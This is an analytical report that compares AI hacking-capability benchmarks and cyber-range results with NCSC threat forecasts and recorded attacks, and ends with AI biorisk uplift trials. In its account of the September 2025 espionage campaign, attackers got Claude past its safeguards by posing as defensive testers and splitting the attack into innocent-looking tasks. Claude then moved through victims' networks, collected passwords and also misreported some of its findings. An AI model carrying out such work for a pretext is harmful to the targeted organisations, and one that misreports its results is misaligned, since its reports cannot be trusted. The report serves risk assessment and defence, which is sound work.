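| METR, software since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, software since 2024 | 2.9 months |

AISI made its own calculation from METR's software results since late 2024 and got 4.2 months at the 80% level, close to its figure for hacking. (METR corrected a mistake in its method in March, so its January figures may have shifted a little.)

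Lyptus and METR both find that progress has sped up, so an assessor has to decide how far back to start the trend. The choice matters much more for long forecasts than for short ones. Over six months, Lyptus's long-run rate multiplies the hacking horizon by 1.5 and AISI's February rate multiplies it by 2.4. Over three years, the factors are 13 and about 200. This gap is a good reason to give a very wide range for the third year, but not to predict no change, since even the slowest rate in the table implies a lot of growth.

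The estimates also depend on which tasks the testers choose. When METR added, removed and corrected tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both calculations used mostly the same models. AISI's trend does not depend on any single model from before Mythos Preview, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

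Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. AISI has only a few for its six longest tasks, and METR has timed people on 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If experts overestimate how long every task takes by the same factor, the horizons will be too long but the doubling time will still be right. If they overestimate long tasks more than short ones, progress will look faster than it was. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

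AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and adds that its results can't show when AI will reach a particular level of ability. An assessor who extends the curve is therefore making an assumption that AISI has not made, and so is an assessor who assumes the latest score will stay the same. In spring 2026, the second assumption was less accurate than the first.

### From single tasks to whole networks

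A real attack involves many steps in a row, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which it can test attacks safely. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on a range called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

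Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a range that includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. This was weak evidence that it couldn't attack such systems because, according to AISI, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the improvement on The Last Ones. But the statement that no model had completed Cooling Tower was out of date within weeks, because of an update to a model AISI had already tested.

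In AISI's results from July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of all on The Last Ones, as The Decoder reported.

Since April AISI had also been building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices, and has no deliberately planted way through. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrator control of the research part of the network. Two models succeeded, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives their typical time and cost.

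| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of managing that. Some reports contrasted the five hours with the five months it took to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly points out that this compares setting a test with passing it. Nobody has published how long human experts would need.

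AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results on 1 December. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to challenge models for much longer. The institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, which shows that even specialists with early access to the models underestimated progress when they tried to predict it.

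AISI's report on Zero Energy lists many caveats, several of which mean that a real attack could be harder. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in much the same position as an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one.

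Other caveats suggest that the test may understate the models' ability, or have an unclear effect. The models had no internet access. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, and it describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. An attacker on a real network would have more to search through, but also more weak points to find.

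### How long restricted access is reassuring

An assessor might accept all these results and still think ordinary criminals pose little danger, because they can't get the models. OpenAI's public version has the safeguards that AISI switched off, and the company vets customers who want broader access for security work.

Developers don't have this kind of control over open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters and run the models privately, where the developer can't monitor use or ban anybody. Users can often remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw copies people already have.

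In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI concludes that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. It performed about as well on individual tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and got about as far on the ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Lyptus puts the lag at 5.7 months. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

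Open models are also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

If the lag holds, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and one should match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The claim that only vetted customers have this capability would then be true for less than a third of the period covered by a two-year assessment.

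A negative result about a restricted model is reassuring for somewhat longer, because a closed model has to succeed and then an open one has to catch up before the result stops applying to everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, could not solve Zero Energy. It took about four months for a closed model to succeed, and it would take another four to seven for an open one to catch up, or 8 to 11 months in total.

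These dates assume that open-weight developers can match the jump of April 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller steps. AISI says its results don't show whether they will, and in July they had not done so. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gave it an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

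Three months later Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model of its size, and announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). If other developers did the same, the lag would grow. But Moonshot evidently thought the model's hacking ability was worth limiting, so the July finding of "well behind" may already have been out of date by October.

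The lag also complicates assessments that count only demonstrated abilities. Closed models have already demonstrated what open models will probably do within months, so assessors can include these abilities without extrapolating test scores. They only have to predict that more people will get access. Leaving these abilities out because criminals can't use the best models yet assumes that access will stay the same, which has little support in the record.

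Some hacking ability has spread through ordinary commercial products, without open weights. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people hacking challenges and access to the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. By April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had tried the same challenges with Claude Code, a product that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer instead of only giving advice (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and the whole set cost less than $20.

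The second study changed both the model and the way people used it, so it doesn't measure how much either one contributed, but this hardly matters for a planner. The finding that AI gave no clear help was probably correct for the chatbots of 2025, but within about eight months anyone who could install a publicly available product could solve the same challenges.

### Do simulated networks predict attacks on defended ones?

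Success on an easy range is poor evidence that the same model can beat a harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones and then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. An assessor would have been wrong to treat its score in July as proof that it could break into a better-protected company.

But success on the easy range, The Last Ones, was a useful sign of what later models would do. Mythos Preview first completed it in April, and two other models were solving a much harder range by November.

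Tests on real products partly check whether results from simulated networks are misleading. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gives models current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in part of a common browser, although the testers had switched off one of the browser's main defences. So the large improvement was not limited to Zero Energy, AISI's simulation.

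In Irregular's tests, neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against what the company calls fully hardened targets. AISI, however, says its results support OpenAI's view that the Astra models can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. The two findings are compatible because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, but less well protected than a network can be. Assessors who describe a target as hardened should therefore say which defences it had.

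Irregular's most useful figures may be its scores for evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every other type of test, but it scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. AISI's published range results could rise sharply without any improvement in evasion, because none of them involved defenders who were watching and could respond.

A simple calculation shows how much detection could matter. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and would always succeed without defenders, who have the same chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. If that chance is 1%, the attack still succeeds 72% of the time. At 5% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 10% only 3%. A perfect score on a range without defenders is consistent with all three detection rates. In practice, the chance of detection varies more than this, and some attacks need far fewer steps, but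 the result depends heavily on the detection rate, which these ranges were not built to measure.

GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to solve Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours, so a security team would have had much less time to notice the newer model. A small firm with nobody on duty at night might not notice it at all, so a range that nobody monitors is probably a fairly realistic test of an attack on such a firm.

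David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI to test clients' defences, told Axios in July that testers were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Zero Energy has since narrowed that gap but not closed it. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders, but warn that these are much more expensive to build and that the results will depend on how skilled the defenders are. AISI is working on such ranges, and its next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. For now, assessors have to estimate the effect of defenders from other evidence, especially records of real attacks.

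## Official cyber threat assessments compared with recorded attacks

Britain's NCSC has published dated forecasts about AI and hacking since January 2024, so its judgements can be compared with attacks on real organisations. It has mostly been right about the kinds of attack to expect, but its first assessment underestimated how much of the work AI would soon do. Unlike attacks on AISI's simulated networks, real attacks involve active defenders, and the attackers are free to use older methods.

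### The probabilities behind the words

The NCSC takes terms such as "likely" from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share. Each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

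People who don't know the yardstick can easily misread these terms. An "unlikely" event has about a one-in-three chance of happening, and few people would ignore a risk that high to their hospital's computers.

If the agency calls ten unrelated events unlikely and means a 30% chance for each, about three should happen. The chance that none happens is about 3%, so if none did, the agency's probabilities would probably be too high.

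A single surprise is still weak evidence against the forecaster. If the agency gave an event a 30% chance and a rival analyst gave it 60%, its occurrence is only a modest reason to trust the rival more next time, because her forecast made it just twice as probable. Even if the agency made 20 unrelated forecasts at 30%, its judgement could be good whether two of the events happened or ten. The NCSC has made fewer than 20 main judgements, and most of them concern the same technology. Scoring them can show what kinds of mistake it made, but not whether its percentages are well chosen.

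### The espionage campaign of September 2025

One campaign affects several of the scores. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, and it published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic was highly confident that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The users targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

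People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. To get around its safeguards, they told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and used them to reach other machines, and sorted the stolen data by value.

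Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign, such as whether to move from searching to attacking. They also had to check Claude's results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

The 80–90% figure is the share of the activity that was automated, but the remaining 10–20% included the decisions about whom to attack and when to go further. Anthropic was unusually well placed to report on the attacks because it could see the group's conversations with Claude. However, it did not publish the technical traces that would have let other security researchers check its account.

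That August, Anthropic had described a case in which a hacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The hacker directed the operation but let Claude select which data to take and used it to help work out how much to demand.

### Scoring the January 2024 assessment

The two years covered by the NCSC's first assessment ended in January 2026.

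| Judgement | Official term | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Open |
| The threat to 2025 will come from improved versions of existing methods | None | Borne out |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out, since none became known |
| Sophisticated uses will be restricted to attackers with good training data, expertise and resources | Highly likely | Partly wrong |
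| AI will give little or no help with moving through a network | None | Wrong |

The first judgement sounds the most certain, but it is hard to test even now that the two years are over. "Highly significant" incidents rose by 50%, according to Jarnecki's (2025) commentary on the NCSC's annual review that year. The NCSC had suggested in 2024 that larger and more complex attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test, because attacks can get worse for many other reasons, and nobody has measured how many there would have been without AI.

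The judgement about existing methods has held up best. According to HSToday, the 2025 review again found attackers using AI to enhance tactics they already had. The judgement was close to a forecast of no change, and it covered the kind of attack rather than the speed, cost or skill involved.

The NCSC was also right about advanced uses, but only because its judgement was limited to the period "before 2025", the first 11 months of a two-year assessment. The espionage campaign came to light in the twentieth month, so a planner who assumed that the judgement held for the full two years would have been wrong.

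The NCSC was half right about who would manage sophisticated uses of AI. The espionage group had expertise and state backing, as the NCSC expected. But the NCSC also thought attackers would need good data to train AI on, and this group used a commercial product with ordinary hacking tools. The extortion case also counts against the NCSC's judgement, since one criminal with a subscription did work that would normally have taken a team.

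The clearest mistake was about lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others on the same network. In its table of expected uplift, the NCSC listed "minimal" for states and organised criminals and "no uplift" for novices. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did much of the lateral movement for a state-backed group. This shows that "minimal" was too low for at least some attackers, though one campaign can't establish how much AI helped attackers in general.

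This mistake looks like anchoring. The NCSC predicted growth in what attackers were already doing with AI, such as writing phishing emails, and expected little from AI in areas where 2023 models were weak.

The assessment's assumption of "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" held. Its glossary gives artificial general intelligence as an example of transformative AI, and nothing of that sort appeared before January 2026. Parts of the assessment were still too low because ordinary progress overtook them, so the assumption doesn't excuse the mistake. Assessors who rule out a breakthrough still have to estimate how far models will improve without one.

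### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

Artex, released in July 2026, is a free, open-source program that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses automatically. By mid-November the FBI was warning that criminals and states were using it to breach government agencies and dozens of critical sectors around the world. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

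The European Commission, the European Union's executive, detected an attack on 22 October. POLITICO reported that the EU's computer emergency team had found signs of Artex. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days.

Some of that disruption came from the Commission's own response. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had temporarily taken down several applications as a precaution (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

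Regnier called the campaign "AI-generated" but did not name the tool. The label also does not specify how much of the work people did. Artex automates finding weaknesses and breaking in, but investigators cannot tell from that who chose the Commission as a target or what the attackers did once inside.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. According to the agency, the tools work faster than human attackers who lack them, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones, so limits on who may use the best models have not stopped attackers from using these tools.

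The NCSC also said that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools were noisy, so they were easy to detect. It thought basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. These attacks had become cheaper and more frequent without becoming more sophisticated.

### Scoring the May 2025 assessment

The NCSC's second assessment extends to 2027 but doesn't specify whether that means the beginning or the end of the year, so the period covered by some of its judgements could end within weeks or last another year.

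| Judgement | Official term | Score by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Open |
| AI hacking tools will reach a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | Borne out |
| AI will increase attacks on systems that lack security updates | Almost certain | Borne out, on early evidence |
| Skilled attackers will use AI automation for scale and evasion | Highly likely | Borne out for scale, open for evasion |
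| Finding and exploiting software flaws will be AI's most significant contribution | Highly likely | Open |
| Technical surprise | Likely | Borne out |

The first judgement is difficult to score because the NCSC did not define "advanced" or "end-to-end". People made several important decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign, so it was not fully automated. The Artex attacks may have been more automated, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, so they were probably not advanced. On a strict reading of those terms, the event the NCSC judged unlikely has not happened in any attack made public so far.

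But the strict reading offers little reassurance. Four months after the assessment, a state-backed group was running attacks in which AI did about nine-tenths of the work, and the remaining human involvement would make little difference to a victim. The NCSC had also stated, without a probability, that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". This had become doubtful as a claim about AI capability by November 2026, when two models took over AISI's hardest simulated network without human guidance. Nobody was actively defending that network, so attacks on well-guarded ones may still need people.

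The NCSC could have improved its judgement by defining which attacks would count. For example, it could have given a probability that, by the end of 2027, investigators would find an attack on a target that met a named security standard, with nobody intervening between the choice of target and the theft of data. Such a forecast would be easier to score, and security managers would know what it meant for their own networks.

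The FBI found both criminals and states using Artex, which is good evidence for the judgement that tools would spread. The tools are still noisy, consistent with the flat evasion scores in Irregular's laboratory tests, so the prediction about evasion remains unresolved. The NCSC expects that future tools could be quieter.

In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of software flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month. Yet Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation of such flaws. The best-documented effect so far is that software owners are finding more of their own mistakes.

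The warning that "technical surprise is likely" proved correct, most obviously when models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026. But it was hard to get wrong, because it did not specify which ability might improve, by how much or when. It acknowledged uncertainty but gave planners nothing to prepare for. A forecast range for a measured quantity, such as the length of hacking task that models could complete, would have been more useful.

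None of the six judgements in the NCSC's May 2025 assessment has yet proved wrong. That is a better record than the 2024 assessment's, though there has been less time to test it. The 2025 assessment was also more accurate than a forecast of no change would have been. It listed what attackers were already doing with AI: researching victims, looking for flaws, tricking people, writing basic malware and processing stolen data. An analyst who expected attackers to continue at that level would have missed both the espionage campaign and the spread of automated tools.

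### The forecasts to 2028 and the December advice

In autumn 2026 the NCSC extended its projections to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It also thought it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks up a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. The NCSC considered it equally likely that China, Russia and other states would be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

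These are forecasts with a stated probability of 80–90%, so the NCSC does not limit itself to demonstrated capabilities. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a press release from early November, refers to attacks "within two years", which suggests that "by 2028" includes most of that year.

News coverage sometimes left out the probability. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presented the attacks as certain in its headline but as likely in its first sentence. On the official scale, "likely" means 55–75%. A company director who read only the headline would have mistaken a forecast for a certainty, and could reasonably feel misled if no attacks occurred.

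ABC News also reports the review's view that AI is more likely to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The NCSC has made some version of this judgement in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It fits the attacks seen so far, but it may be the forecast most likely to prove wrong. The week before the review came out, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws in a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. Researchers had found the flaws with AI, and an attacker with a comparable model could have found them first.

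Another of the NCSC's forecasts seems to have come true early. In a lecture reported by RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* in June 2026, Horne warned that by 2028 attackers would likely be using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. The marked rise began that September and involved known weaknesses, though the NCSC did not say how many of the targets were old systems. A forecast with a distant deadline is correct whether the event takes three months or two years, but the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding when to replace old systems.

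On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) went further, responding to the AISI results by telling organisations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026), any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely to be out of date. That presumably includes the NCSC's own analysis of May 2025, which was intended to apply until 2027.

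The advice combined a laboratory result with a forecast. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those below basic official standards. It expected open models to reach similar ability during 2027. It also said that the tests did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable.

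"Possible" is not a term on the official yardstick and could mean almost any probability. If the NCSC used "likely" in the official sense, it meant a chance of at least 55%. This was a blog post, and quick advice has different needs from a formal assessment. Still, a percentage would have helped readers decide how urgently to act on the post's main request, which was to install security updates within hours instead of days.

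### "Not years, it is months"

Like the NCSC, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, expected rapid change. Its joint statement of 22 June 2026, which Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls rare, said that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance warned that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months and would transform both attack and defence.

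The prediction about timing has been fairly accurate. According to the NCSC, AI-assisted attacks started to rise markedly in September, less than four months after the warning. The claim that AI will transform attack and defence is much harder to assess, and so far the evidence for it comes more from laboratories and software companies than from victims.

Some informed evidence supports scepticism. Sanabria's impression was that attackers were not using more zero-days, and the NCSC itself said in November that the new tools gave attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. Security agencies also have a reason to sound urgent, because it is easier to win money for an emergency than for routine maintenance. The 2026 review announced £130 million for two new AI defence projects.

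These objections are more convincing against expecting exotic new attacks than against the forecast that risk would rise. A familiar attack can do more damage when it becomes easy enough to try on thousands of organisations. Horne made the same distinction, saying the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit at scale.

In early November, officials still said that exploitation had not risen in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had begun rising in September. The two statements concern slightly different measures, so they may not conflict. But the agency took more than two months to report the change publicly, and an assessor waiting for recorded attacks would have lost that time.

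### Why recorded harm has lagged behind ability

Attackers' incentives explain much of why AI has not already caused more damage, even though it can take over a simulated company for a few hundred dollars. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and tricking people. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. A criminal who can log in with a stolen password gains little from a model that can find an unknown flaw.

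Older methods can also do great harm. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025. Britain and the EU said Russia's security service attacked Poland's energy grid that December, and the NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. The Next Web's account mentions no role for AI in either case. Attackers may not have needed AI yet, so an assessor who notices only that it has not caused the worst attacks might underestimate what it adds.

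Defenders also use AI, and they often have legal access to better models and permission to examine the systems they protect. The British government planned a four-week trial using AI to find weaknesses in its own networks, and expanded it after the system found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The NCSC believes defenders will keep an advantage because they can monitor and change their own systems. However, David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

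Finding a flaw protects only the people who install the fix. A security update can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then look for anyone who hasn't updated. AI speeds up that work too. The large number of fixes in 2026 could therefore make well-run organisations safer and neglected ones less safe, which is the "digital divide" the NCSC predicted in 2025.

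Under-reporting explains another part of the gap. The Commission took four weeks to confirm its attack, and did so only after a news report. Regnier argued that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a sensible reason, but withholding the information also keeps evidence from outside assessors. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, while its early-warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises. Some of those alerts must have been false alarms or concerned minor problems, but the difference suggests that many intrusions are missing from the official count.

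Even a victim who reports an attack may not know that AI was involved. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have had those records. As attackers move to open models, such records, which are the best kind of evidence, could become scarcer even as attackers use AI more.

Official totals are also difficult to compare over time. According to TechRound, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in its 2025 review, and Horne said the number had stayed "fairly steady" since. The total in the 2026 review is 80. At the earlier rate of 17 a month, the total would have passed 80 in five months, so either incidents fell sharply later in the year or the two reviews counted them differently. Computer Weekly reports 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and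 its supporting organisations between January and May 2026. Given these discrepancies, the apparent fall to 80 is not good evidence that AI has made little difference.

A rapid increase in AI attacks could also be hard to see in the total at first. If 2% of the 1,831 reports had involved mostly automated attacks, that would be 37 incidents. Doubling them would add only 37 more, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. Four doublings would bring the number of these incidents to nearly 600.

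Under-reporting is a poor explanation for the absence of disasters, because people would notice a regional blackout, but it is a better explanation for why smaller AI-assisted break-ins seem rare. Incentives and older methods probably explain more of the gap between what models can do and what attackers do with them, but 2026 suggests that this gap can close quickly. In April, a publicly available product could solve hacking challenges that had defeated novices using chatbots. A free attack tool came out in July, and by September AI-assisted attacks were rising.

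The five-month gap between April and September is only one example, and the order of events does not prove that the tool caused the rise. Still, attackers seem to have adopted AI readily once a convenient tool was available. A five-month lag might justify leaving a capability newly shown in the laboratory out of a forecast for the next few weeks, but it would be a weak reason to leave it out of a two-year assessment.

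## Biological misuse: trials of how much AI helps

There is no public record of a biological attack in which AI gave real help, so forecasts about biological misuse can't be checked against past cases the way forecasts about hacking can be checked against thousands of reported break-ins. Biosecurity assessors get their best evidence from a handful of trials in which some people attempt a related task with AI and others without it.

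AI gave no clear help on written tasks in 2023, but by 2025 it helped novices a lot. In the largest laboratory trial, also from 2025, it did not help them finish the work. An assessor therefore has to decide which result to extrapolate.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, often novices, and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The internet-only group is essential because so much dangerous information is already online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of early studies, describes an exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about biological weapons. Without a comparison group, such an exercise can show what a chatbot will tell people, but not whether a search engine would have helped them as much.

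Like other tests of dangerous abilities, these trials use safer proxy tasks. Participants write a plan, answer difficult questions or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Experts then grade the results, ideally without knowing who had access to AI.

AI may have helped even if a trial finds no statistically significant difference. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. Small trials have low power, and so do larger ones in which almost everybody fails. A null result also applies only to the models tested, and to people about as good at using them as the participants were.

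### The null results of January 2024

For the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan an imaginary attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Specialists rated on a 9-point scale how likely each plan was to work.

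Plans made with AI averaged 3.30 and those made without it 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for AI's effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the results are consistent with AI making plans noticeably worse or somewhat better.

The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than AI did. RAND added a team of experienced AI users with no background in biology, and its plan got the highest score, although that plan skipped a review step that lowered the other scores. The researchers credited the team's diligent reading of scientific papers rather than the model. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards. An attacker who could get around them might have received more help.

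OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of each group and set everyone written tasks about the stages of making a biological threat. The model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

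Neither gain was statistically significant, but that result depended partly on OpenAI's statistical method. OpenAI compared the groups on many measures, which makes it more likely that one difference will look significant by chance, so it required stronger evidence for each. It noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. Corrections like this reduce false alarms but make real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself warned that missing a danger could have much worse consequences than a false alarm.

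The experts also had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. The students' smaller gain may therefore have had little to do with their lack of expertise.

Both studies tested models from mid-2023, and neither claimed that its result would hold for later ones. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Their finding described the 2023 models fairly, but it did not show how soon it would stop being true.

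### When models overtook virologists on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In its hardest version, each question lists several statements, and a model must select all the true ones and no false ones. According to Anthropic, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

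The talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* says that GPT-4o matched the median virologist on one such test. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists in early 2025, according to an article published by METR (2026). By then the test could no longer show much about whether a new model was dangerous.

Trials with people were rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven leading AI developers, Anthropic, with running one. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% (±13 points), people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13 points), and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%.

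Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the AI group's score by the internet-only group's. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, close enough to 2.8 that Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

A ratio is an unreliable basis for a decision when the groups are this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same model would have crossed the threshold, with an uplift of almost 2.9. An uplift of 5 was impossible in this trial because a perfect score is only four times 25%. Every participant made at least one critical error, including those who wrote the better plans.

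Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to RAND's. If so, the 2024 finding about written plans stopped being true of the best models less than a year and a half after RAND published it. A two-year assessment that relied on the finding would have been out of date for its last several months.

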